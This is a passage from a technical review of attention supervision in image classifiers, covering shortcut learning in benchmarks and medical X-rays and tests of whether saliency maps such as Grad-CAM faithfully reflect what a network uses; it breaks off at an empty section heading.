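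The gain from GALS depends just as much on the baseline. Using the same type of network and ordinary training, Petryk and colleagues reached 34.3% on Waterbirds-100, while Liu and colleagues reached 46.4%. The gain from GALS was 22 points in the first study and 9 in the second, mainly because Liu and colleagues' unguided network scored higher.

GALS also made little difference on average on two other datasets. In MetaShift, the task is to classify cats and dogs that appear among unfamiliar objects, and in Spawrious it is to classify dog breeds in unfamiliar landscapes. GALS averaged 66.0% worst-group accuracy over four versions of MetaShift, compared with 67.3% for ordinary training. Over six versions of Spawrious, GALS averaged 66.0% and ordinary training 64.9%, with large gains from GALS on some versions and losses on others.

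SupER, Liu and colleagues' method, makes much better use of the same kind of teaching map. It divides the image's features into two sets, each with its own classifier. One loss pulls the first classifier's map towards CLIP's map for "a bird" and the second classifier's map towards the reverse of CLIP's map. Another loss encourages individual features to vary independently of one another. At test time, SupER discards the second classifier and its background features.

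On Waterbirds-100 this reached 79.7%, only 3.3 points below a network given images without backgrounds. Guidance can therefore be far more effective than GALS suggests, at least when the training set has no exceptions for the other methods to exploit. On MetaShift, increasing the weight of the map loss first raised worst-group accuracy and then lowered it. On Spawrious, changing the wording from "dog" to "animal" lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average.

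These results come from SupER's inventors, who stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation images peaked. They did this to match earlier work, but this stopping rule uses the kind of information that Rao and colleagues deliberately excluded. On the 95% version, several methods score higher than the network trained and tested on birds alone. Liu and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have tuned their methods to this benchmark.

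Another, simpler weakness of Waterbirds is that the bird tends to be in the middle of the image. *$A^2$* (2026) reports tests with DINOv2, a family of transformers pretrained without labels. With the smallest model, random crops gave a worst-group accuracy of 32.4%, while centre crops gave 78.7%. With the largest, centre crops reached 94.9%, five points higher than the paper's own method of choosing the crop by attention.

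A fixed crop contains no information about any particular image. Some of the improvement from boxes and phrases on Waterbirds may therefore come from teaching the network to favour the middle of the frame. Training with the same central blob as the teaching map for every image would measure how much of the improvement comes from this, but neither Rao and colleagues nor Petryk and colleagues report that comparison.

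## Medical images: guidance and accuracy on new data

Medical images already contain shortcuts, unlike the images in Waterbirds, where researchers added the shortcut deliberately. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, image resolution and hospital-specific markers among the features that a classifier can learn instead of signs of disease.

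Attention supervision is used mainly in medicine, because experts can mark the relevant region and because labelled scans are scarce, so a network has few examples from which to learn where to look. VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, includes boxes that radiologists drew around 14 kinds of abnormality. If a classifier relies on a shortcut outside the boxes, guiding its attention to the boxes should make it more accurate on data from other sources.

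### A built-in link between hospital and disease

Researchers often infer that a medical classifier will fail on new data when its saliency map highlights the wrong anatomy, such as the shoulder instead of the heart. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this inference in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. If it is sound, training methods that move the map onto the right anatomy should also improve accuracy on shifted data, as they expected when they began the work.

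Viviano and colleagues' first task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and the NIH's ChestX-ray8. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 90% of those without it from the NIH. The 2,770 test images reversed these proportions. The mask was a plain circle that excludes the edges of the picture. The researchers chose it because networks trained on these collections in earlier work by Zech and colleagues had often highlighted the shoulder.

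The second task was to detect pneumonia, which was linked here to the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the test 90% had the other. There were 2,696 training images and 1,348 test images, with boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

The results are given as AUCs, where random guessing scores 0.5. A rule that used only the hospital, or only the view, would have an AUC of 0.90 on the training images and 0.10 on the test images.

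Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with five alternatives. The simplest, masked training, shuffles the pixels outside the marked region every time the network sees an image, and leaves the test images intact. ActDiff, their own method, shows the network both the intact image $x$ and the shuffled version $x_{\text{masked}}$, and penalises the difference between the resulting features $o$:

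$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The loss compares features after average pooling, so it compares what the network has detected but not where. An adversarial version trains a second network to predict from the features whether the image was masked, and trains the classifier to make that prediction impossible. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores with respect to pixels outside the region. The fifth method is Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty.

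To score a map, they selected its highest-valued pixels, equal in number to the pixels in the mask, and calculated the IoU of the selection and the mask. Because the two areas are equal, an IoU of 0.33 means about half of the selected pixels lie inside the mask, and 0.58 means nearly three quarters do. The maps in this table come from integrated gradients, and all values are averages of ten runs.

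| Training | AUC, hospital link | Map IoU, hospital link | AUC, view link | Map IoU, view link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Without a link between hospital and disease, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task, so the link lowered its AUC by 0.23. Masked training recovered the most of that loss, 0.07, but hardly changed the map. The map changed most with ActDiff, which recovered only 0.03, less than the standard deviation of the ordinary network's runs.

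With the view link, AUC and map placement diverged further. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.20, close to that of a rule using only the view. ActDiff raised it to 0.68, the largest gain in the table, but the share of selected pixels inside the boxes fell from about 10% to 4%. When Viviano and colleagues computed maps from plain pixel gradients, GradMask's were the best placed (an IoU of 0.17, against 0.10 for ordinary training), but its AUC was no better than guessing.

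Occlusion maps, made by blanking out one part of the image at a time and recording how much the scores change, gave the same result. On the view link, ActDiff's occlusion IoU was 0.04, against 0.08 for the ordinary network.

Results on an artificial dataset matched the original hypothesis. Networks had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. In training, which bottom corner held a small square predicted the answer, and the test pictures swapped the corners. Across all runs, networks with better maps had higher AUCs. Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship on the X-rays.

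### Shortcuts without a location

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". The square in the artificial pictures has a location, but the differences between two hospitals' X-rays may not. Suppose that one hospital's scanner makes every pixel ten grey levels brighter. A network can measure this brightness inside the outline of the heart. Its map would then have all its energy in the box, and the gradient outside would be zero, even though the network was still identifying the hospital. Differences in contrast would have the same effect.

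*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) describes a real case, the Camelyon17 collection of tissue slides from five hospitals. The task is to recognise tumours, but the hospitals stain the tissue and calibrate their scanners differently. The stain colours both the tumour and the tissue around it, so even a perfect outline of the tumour would contain the shortcut. The paper's method, which uses no outlines, reached 95.4% accuracy on slides from hospitals seen in training and 83.3% on slides from two new hospitals, where it beat ordinary training by only 1.6 points.

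The view shortcut in the pneumonia data was probably present both inside and outside the boxes. Viviano and colleagues averaged the training images of sick patients and those of healthy patients, and the two averages differed in the shoulders and torso but also in the lungs, where the boxes are. Guidance could keep the network from using the shoulders but not from recognising the view from the lungs.

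They offer another reason why the guided networks still highlighted areas outside the mask. A filter that a network learned inside the region can also respond to similar features outside it. Masked training is especially prone to this because the training images never include normal surroundings, so the network isn't trained to ignore them.

Masked training and ActDiff both use only the mask, and both raised the AUC, so some of the harmful information seems to have been outside the marked region. A missing location therefore does not explain everything in the table. The maps didn't reflect the change, and the experiments do not show why. Either the networks still responded to the area outside the region in ways that no longer hurt their predictions, or the maps represented the networks inaccurately.

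### How far the finding reaches

Viviano and colleagues themselves warn against drawing a strong conclusion, because they used small medical datasets with an extreme shift. Several details of the experiments add to the doubt.

In the heart experiment, attention counted as good whenever it fell inside a circle, so a map could move from the shoulder to the middle of the chest and get a high IoU but still miss the heart.

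The comparison is also a weak test of the gradient penalty. The search for its weight $\lambda$ covered values from 0.0001 to 10 and selected 0.0001 for both linked datasets, which nearly switches the penalty off. Ross and colleagues had mostly used values of about 1,000, but the numbers are hard to compare because programs average the loss differently.

ActDiff's success on the view link may not be due entirely to its penalty. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search with a wider range of penalty weights and got an AUC of 0.71 with a $\lambda$ of less than a trillionth. They suspect that the penalty is unusually powerful on this dataset because the boxes are small. But a term with that weight should have almost no effect on training, so something else probably contributed to the gain. One candidate is the learning rate, which was far lower than for the ordinary network.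 Another is that ActDiff passes shuffled images through the network, which can alter the running averages in its normalisation layers regardless of $\lambda$. Accuracy still changed greatly without a better map, but the result is weak evidence that the penalty caused the change.

The researchers also chose the settings on validation images in which the link was already reversed, as in the test. Someone with data from only the original sources couldn't do this. In a second appendix, the validation images had the same link as the training images, and $\lambda$ was fixed at 1:

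| Training | Validation AUC, hospital link | Test AUC, hospital link | Validation AUC, view link | Test AUC, view link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked images | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

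When the diagnosis was linked to the hospital, masked training and GradMask still helped. When it was linked to the imaging view, every method did worse than guessing on the test data, and most validation scores did not predict this. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validation data from a different environment, even if nobody knows exactly how it differs.

Guidance can also reduce performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When pneumonia was unrelated to the view, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for adversarial training, 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for masked training. The two gradient methods scored only 0.01 below the ordinary network.

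These results are consistent with the boat experiment with GAIN, where masks improved both the map and the accuracy on unusual pictures. The water and the boat occupy separate pixels, as do the square and the crosses. The X-ray results show that the map can improve without accuracy on new data improving, so a better-placed map is poor evidence that a medical classifier will work elsewhere.

### Marking the bone in fracture images

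In *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification*, Liao, Liao and colleagues (2022) report a more encouraging result from testing their method at a second hospital. They trained ResNet-50 networks on two datasets of X-rays from a hospital in Adelaide, one with 200 studies of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, and the other with 478 of the ankle. (A study is the set of pictures from one examination.) In their example images, the unguided networks relied partly on lettering on the X-ray, such as the "R" that marks a right hand.

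The annotators marked the bone that the network should examine, rather than the fracture itself, because some fractures were visible only on CT or MRI scans. A line drawn down the middle of the bone took 24 seconds per study, a box took 31 seconds and a full outline took 117 seconds. All three worked about equally well.

Liao and colleagues changed the network as well as the loss. An ordinary network averages the CAM to get the class score, so a small bone in a large picture has little influence. They replaced the average with a weighted sum in which high cells count for more. Leaving out a constant, the score for class $c$ is

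$$S^c = \sum_{i,j} w^c_{ij} M^c_{ij}, \qquad w^c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(M^c_{ij})}{\sum_{u,v}\exp(M^c_{uv})} .$$

For the toy CAM (4, 0; 0, 2), the score becomes 3.64 instead of 1.5, and the top left cell supplies 94% of it instead of two thirds. The guidance loss for one class uses the same kind of weights, calculated on a map enlarged to the size of the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\log w^c_{ij},$$

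where $B$ is the set of $N$ marked pixels. The weights add up to 1 over the whole image, so evidence elsewhere lowers the weights on the bone and raises the loss. The same region serves for every class, including "no fracture".

The table shows the share of studies that the networks classified correctly, averaged over five runs. The ankle networks classified each study as one of three fracture types or no fracture. The last column gives the best guided setting for 512 × 512 pixel images in the wrist test and the best guided setting overall in the ankle tests.

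| Test | Ordinary network | New pooling without guidance | New pooling with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist, Adelaide | 76.4% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Ankle, Adelaide | 69.0% | 70.4% | 80.6% |
| Ankle, Groningen | 75.4% | 80.5% | 87.0% |

The Groningen images came from a hospital in another country, and the networks had not trained on any of them. Guidance raised accuracy on these images by 6.5 points over the new pooling alone, equivalent to about ten more correct classifications among the 157 studies. All nine guided settings scored between 84.5% and 87.0%, which limits how much picking the best one after the test could inflate the result.

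The Adelaide test had equal numbers of all four classes, while most of the Groningen studies belonged to the two classes most common in training, so the higher accuracy in Groningen doesn't mean that the networks worked better there.

These results show that guidance can help at a new hospital, but not why. The guided networks may have stopped using the lettering. The guidance may also have helped by indicating the relevant bone, which is hard to learn from a few hundred studies. Liao and colleagues show the maps only as examples and report no measure of localisation to compare with the accuracy.

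### A separate box for each finding

Two 2026 studies measured localisation in detail on VinDr-CXR. In the first, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained DenseNet-121 networks to classify one finding at a time, such as fluid around the lungs, as present or absent. They covered seven findings, each with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive images and as many negative ones.

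Their loss keeps the strongest half of the Grad-CAM map, $\hat H^+$, and penalises the share of it outside the radiologists' boxes $B$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}\hat H^+_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\hat H^+_{ij}} .$$

Like Rao and colleagues' Energy loss, it does not require the map to fill the box, which often contains a good deal of healthy tissue. (The paper defines $\hat H^+$ as a grid of zeros and ones. A hard threshold like that would block the gradient, so the program presumably keeps the map's values or uses a smooth substitute.)

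Median test accuracy hardly changed as the weight of the guidance loss rose from 0.25 to 1, but mean accuracy fell slightly, and it fell more for some findings than for others. In the example that Faruqui and Dubey plot, guidance lowered the best validation accuracy by about one percentage point. At higher weights, a larger share of the map lay inside the boxes, but the map reached fewer boxes. In a thesis at Missouri State University, Faruqui reports that guidance improved localisation about three- to sevenfold for these yes-or-no tasks.

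They also compared several scores from which to calculate the Grad-CAM map during training, and report that differences between raw class scores work better than differences between probabilities, with the squared score difference best. This ranking is doubtful. Let $d$ be the difference between the two class scores. The difference between the probabilities is $\tanh(d/2)$, so six of the seven options have the form $h(d)$, and by the chain rule

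$$\frac{\partial h(d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = h'(d)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

The factor $h'(d)$ is a single number for the whole image, so rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes this factor if it is positive. The plain score difference and the plain probability difference therefore give the same map. The squared and absolute versions also give that map when the network favours the correct answer. Otherwise, they give its reverse. The ranking more likely comes from rounding errors or chance differences between single runs than from the formulas.

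The seventh option, the score for the disease alone, does give a different map, and it localised poorly.

One X-ray often shows several findings. If a network has to report all of them, a loss that merges their boxes into one mask can reward the "enlarged heart" map for highlighting fluid beside the lung. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, avoid this by calculating a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding present and penalising only the evidence outside that finding's own boxes. They average the penalties within each finding, then across findings, so common findings don't dominate the loss.

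The experiment used 12,000 images for training and 1,500 for testing, with all 14 findings. For EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network, guidance raised the share of the map inside the correct boxes from 0.140 to 0.625. The lowest weight tested, 0.1, already gave 0.553. The F1 score pooled over all findings barely changed, from 0.690 to 0.692. Three transformers showed a similar pattern, with much better maps and F1 changes between −0.014 and +0.037. Guidance helped least with findings whose boxes were smaller than one cell of the map.

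So the map moved a lot, while the predictions stayed about as accurate. The network may now use new evidence inside the boxes that works as well on these images as the old evidence did. Or it may still use the old evidence, and only the way Grad-CAM displays it has changed. Faruqui and Dubey state that their results don't establish faithfulness, because they used the same kind of map for training and scoring. They trained each configuration only once, and neither study tested a network on images from outside VinDr-CXR, so it is unknown whether the better maps would help at another hospital.

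### Radiologists' eye movements

If a camera records where experts look, they don't need to draw anything. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) describes a loss that matches a network's attention map to such recordings. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) instead used gaze recordings to edit the training images. Five radiologists and three trainees had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. The researchers darkened whatever the reader had not looked at, which gave 5,685 images. They trained whole networks on these images to grade the severity of lung disease, then froze each network and trained new final layers on the intact X-rays.

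On 2,897 other X-rays from the same health system, recordings from all eight readers raised the F1 score, averaged over the four grades, by 7.5 percentage points across seven types of network. Panels of three or five readers added 5.3 to 5.9 points. A single reader's recordings added 1.9 points on average, a gain that could be due to chance. The convolutional networks gained most, and one of the two transformers got worse.

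The comparison is uneven, however, because the networks without eye-movement data had only their final layers trained. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that some or all of the gain may come from retraining the earlier layers on X-rays, whether or not areas of the images were darkened.

They also tested the networks on two outside collections without further training. On one, using all eight readers' recordings raised the AUC for telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones from 68.8% to 73.0%. On the other, the AUC rose from 67.4% to 68.2%, which was not statistically significant, and using only one reader's recordings lowered it by 1.4 points on average. The reader whose recordings had helped most on X-rays from the original collection ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

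## How to test whether a trained attention map is faithful

Faruqui and Dubey's guidance moved the maps into the radiologists' boxes but hardly changed the F1 score. Sarpong and Commey note that a map can change almost arbitrarily with very little change in the prediction. Looking at a guided network's map is therefore not enough to find out what the network uses, so researchers randomise its weights, delete parts of the image, corrupt only the object or only the background, and plant shortcuts. Each test catches some errors and misses others, which is easiest to see on a network small enough to work out by hand.

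### A map on the object, a score from the background

Here is a constructed example. A picture has two pixels, an object with value $o$ and, to its right, a background with value $b$. The network has one filter with weights $(u, v, w)$ for the pixel on the left, the pixel itself and the pixel on the right, and anything beyond the edge of the picture counts as zero. The two cells of its feature map are

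$$A_{\text{object}} = v\,o + w\,b, \qquad A_{\text{background}} = u\,o + v\,b .$$

The class score is their sum, so the CAM is simply the feature map.

With the weights (0, 0, 1), the filter sets each cell to the value of the pixel on its right. The object cell therefore equals $b$, the value of the background pixel, which is within the cell's receptive field (the pixels that can influence it). The background cell is zero. The attention map lies entirely on the object even though the score depends only on the background.

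Suppose that $o = b = 4$ in every training picture, so the background predicts the label as well as the object does. The table compares three filters and gives each filter's score after we set one pixel to zero.

| Filter | Map (object, background) | Energy in box | Score | Score without the object | Score without the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (4, 4) | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
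| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first network has a perfect attention map even though it ignores the object, while the third has the worst possible map even though it uses only the object. Both give a score of 4 on every training picture, so their classification losses are equal. Adding a guidance loss therefore makes training favor the first network, because its total loss is lower.

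Changing the guidance loss doesn't help if the new loss still acts on this map. Rao and colleagues' four losses all reach their minimum at (4, 0). A richer network could put $o$ in the object cell and have the same map, score and total loss as the network that copies $b$, so no value of $\lambda$ can separate the two. A penalty on the pixel gradient could separate them, because for the copying network that gradient is 0 at the object and 1 at the background.

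The example is extreme because the object always sits on the left and the background always agrees with it. But cells in the last layer of a deep network usually draw on a large part of the picture, so training could produce a similar result in ordinary classifiers. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### How Grad-CAM can mark cells the network ignores

In the two-pixel network, the map describes the cells correctly, and the error comes from relating cells to pixels. Grad-CAM can add a second error by misrepresenting how the cells contribute to the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace this second error to averaging the gradient over a feature map.

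A classifier might have one feature map with an object cell and a background cell, both with the value 3, and a last layer that weights the object cell by 2 and the background cell by 0. The score is 6, all from the object cell. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 1 and produces the map (3, 3), which marks the background as strongly as the object. If the weights are 3 and −1 instead, the score and the map stay the same, although the background cell now contributes −3 to the score.

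HiResCAM leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij} .$$

For the two sets of weights, this gives (6, 0) and (9, −3), which are the cells' actual contributions to the score. Draelos and Carin prove that this holds at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in a single fully connected layer (one layer of weighted sums). With several such layers, or at an earlier layer, neither method is guaranteed to give the actual contributions.

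Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map for networks that average each feature map and then apply one layer of class weights, as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet do. In these networks, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients doesn't change them, and both maps equal the CAM up to a constant factor. Switching to HiResCAM at the last layer would therefore not change the maps for most of the guided ResNets and DenseNets described so far.

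Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that they had to build without the average pooling. Grad-CAM's maps did not match the networks' computation, but on PASCAL VOC 2012 they overlapped the objects slightly better, with a mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Online workers also compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, and for most classes they found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM's focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM's.

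Draelos and Carin conclude that IoU must never be used to judge an explanation method. They allow it for judging a model if the explanation method is guaranteed to be faithful, because a high IoU would then mean the model predicts from areas within the object. The two-pixel network is a counterexample. It ends in pooling and one set of weights, so the guarantee applies to both CAM and HiResCAM, yet both maps fall entirely on an object that the network ignores. The proof covers cells of the last layer. Draelos and Carin justify laying those cells over the photograph by saying that typical networks preserve spatial relationships. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary network but riskier after training has rewarded activity in particular cells.

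### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network or training data, produces pictures much like some explanation maps. The paper proposes two tests to detect such maps.

One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compares each new map with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. If the map barely changes, it can't reflect what the network has learned. A second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it does not depend on the relation between images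 and labels.

| Kind of map | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed |
| Pixel times gradient | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation is a pixel gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by a Grad-CAM map. The output of both methods stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The two methods with mixed results multiply the gradient by the image. The signs of their values became random almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird because the image itself is part of the product.

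Grad-CAM passed overall, but by one of the similarity measures, the structural similarity index, its maps for the Inception v3 network stayed as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since the test rejects maps that don't depend on the network's weights but doesn't show that the others describe the network correctly. In the two-pixel network, replacing (0, 0, 1) with random weights changes the map, so its misleading CAM passes. The test is even weaker for supervised maps, because guidance works by changing weights, and randomising those weights destroys its effect on the map whether or not the map was faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* and *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a classifier of crop diseases, both report that Grad-CAM maps collapsed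 to a nearly uniform field after randomisation. These results show little more than that Grad-CAM wasn't acting as an edge detector.

### Deleting and inserting regions by rank

Deletion removes pixels from the image in the order the map ranks them, and insertion restores them in the same order. Both tests, which Mitsuhara and colleagues used on their gates, record the class score at each step. For a faithful map, the area under the resulting curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classes both as faithfulness measures, in contrast to localisation measures such as the pointing game.

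The deletion test shows that the two-pixel network's map is unfaithful. The map ranks the object pixel first, but deleting that pixel leaves the score at 4, and the score drops to 0 only when the second pixel is deleted. The area under this curve is 0.75 of the largest possible area, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random order and 0.25 for the reverse order. A smaller area is better in this test, so the map does worse than chance.

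That result depends on filling the deleted pixels with zeros. If the test fills them with the picture's average value, which is 4, nothing changes and every order looks equally bad. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and a transformer-based method did best in the deletion test on breast MRI scans, but which of the two came first depended on the filling. Elisha and colleagues, by contrast, found the same trends with black pixels, blur and noise. The choice of filling can have a large effect. Schramowski and colleagues' leaf classifier fell to chance with one of two background fillings but not the other.

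Deletion and insertion can also rank the same two maps differently. Suppose a classifier's duck score is 0.6 if either the head or the tail is visible, plus 0.4 if there is water. One map marks only the head and another only the water. Insertion ranks the head map higher, because the head alone scores 0.6 and the water alone scores 0.4. Deletion ranks the water map higher, because removing the water lowers the score by 0.4, while removing the head leaves it unchanged because the tail is still visible.

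Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They sort eight criteria by the claim each one tests. Some test whether the numbers in the map predict changes in the score. Others test whether the score falls when the marked features are removed, or whether those features are enough on their own. They argue that no criterion is correct in general, because a heatmap alone doesn't determine which claim to test, so the choice must depend on how the map will be used.

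People generally add attention supervision to stop the classifier from depending on anything outside the marked region. The test closest to that aim is to perturb the features outside the region and check that the prediction stays the same. A map can do well on deletion and still fail this test. For the classifier above, a map of the duck's head and tail together would do so, because removing both lowers the classifier's output by 0.6, the most that removing any two parts can, but the prediction still depends on the water.

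### When the tighter map was less faithful

In the sign-language study's measurements, neatness and faithfulness did not go together. The study ran the tests on 200 images with both Grad-CAM and the tighter-fitting Grad-CAM++, filling deleted pixels from a blurred copy of the image. The last column gives the average loss of confidence after multiplying the image by the map, which darkens everything the map marks as unimportant.

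| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Grad-CAM++, tighter | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Grad-CAM, broader | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

The broader map did better on all three, which supports the researchers' judgement that the network uses the whole hand.

The last column overstates the difference because it favours large maps. A map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image untouched and cause no drop. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels, so they are better evidence here. But the result comes from one network and one kind of filling, with coarse maps and no error bars. Both maps describe the same network, which wasn't trained on masks, so the comparison doesn't measure how supervision affects faithfulness.

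*AgroVisNet* reports a similar test, also on 200 images, with average drops of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. Its insertion areas were 0.932 and 0.925, against 0.902 for a random order. These margins are so small that the insertion test gives almost no evidence about whether either map is faithful. A random scatter of sharp pixels over a blurred leaf is probably enough for the classifier to recognise the disease.

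### Corrupting only the object or only the background

A researcher can also test the classifier without using the map. Given boxes or masks marking the object in the test images, the researcher corrupts everything inside them, for instance with noise, and measures accuracy, then does the same with everything outside. If the classifier uses the object, accuracy should drop when the object is corrupted and hardly change when the background is. The two-pixel network shows the reverse, scoring 4 without the object and 0 without the background.

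Running both corruptions before and after guidance tests whether guidance has changed what the classifier relies on. If the map has moved onto the object but corrupting the background still harms predictions as much as before, the classifier still relies on the background as much as it did.

Corrupting more of a picture usually lowers the classifier's score more, so the test should control for the size of the corrupted area. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) compares deleting the regions that people had marked as evidence with deleting random regions of the same area. Deleting the marked regions had much larger effects. But masks that covered too much, or the whole image, could lower the score even further while matching the human masks less well. A large drop therefore shows that a region matters to the classifier, but not that its outline is right.

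Blanking can also miss a dependence. Suppose the score is the larger of $o$ and $b$, and both are 4. Removing either pixel alone leaves the score at 4, so neither seems to matter. Yet the network would still misclassify a picture whose background suggests another class. Swapping in a misleading background is the harder test, which the boats without water and the mismatched birds in Waterbirds provide. Viviano and colleagues' reversed X-ray collections provided the same kind of test for shortcuts with no clear outline, and better-placed maps were not associated with better accuracy there.

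### Planting a shortcut

All these tests estimate what a network uses, and researchers can check the estimate by planting a shortcut themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The images were hand X-rays (for estimating bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

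They did not assume that the networks had learned the shortcut. For a signal $c$ planted in class $j$, they measured how often adding the signal to a clean picture turns some other answer into $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with } c) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \ne j\big).$$

Networks above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut. Networks below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

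The researchers then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. The score is the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical and values above about 0.75 mean very similar. These are the results for the tag:

| Map | Hands, shortcut network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, shortcut network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
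| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients produced maps that looked slightly more like a tag detector's for the normal network than for the actual tag detector. None of the methods handled the blur reliably.

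A shortcut that nobody suspects is even harder to find, because the pictures being inspected may not contain it. On pictures without the shortcut, the maps of shortcut and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning. On their own scale, though, those values mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. It remains unclear whether anyone could recognize the difference as a sign of a problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts and proposes a way to compare explanations.

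A study suggests that people can't easily use the difference. Its 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 to 5. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for the shortcut network was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "tag".

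This study did not include Grad-CAM, so the false alarms may not occur with it. It also did not include guided networks, but its design would suit them well because the score above measures reliance on the shortcut without using a map.

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter test for models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers trained two models of the same design. One had to work out, for example, which red squares lie left of a blue circle, while the other could succeed by counting all the red squares. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two models.

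### Training on the measure

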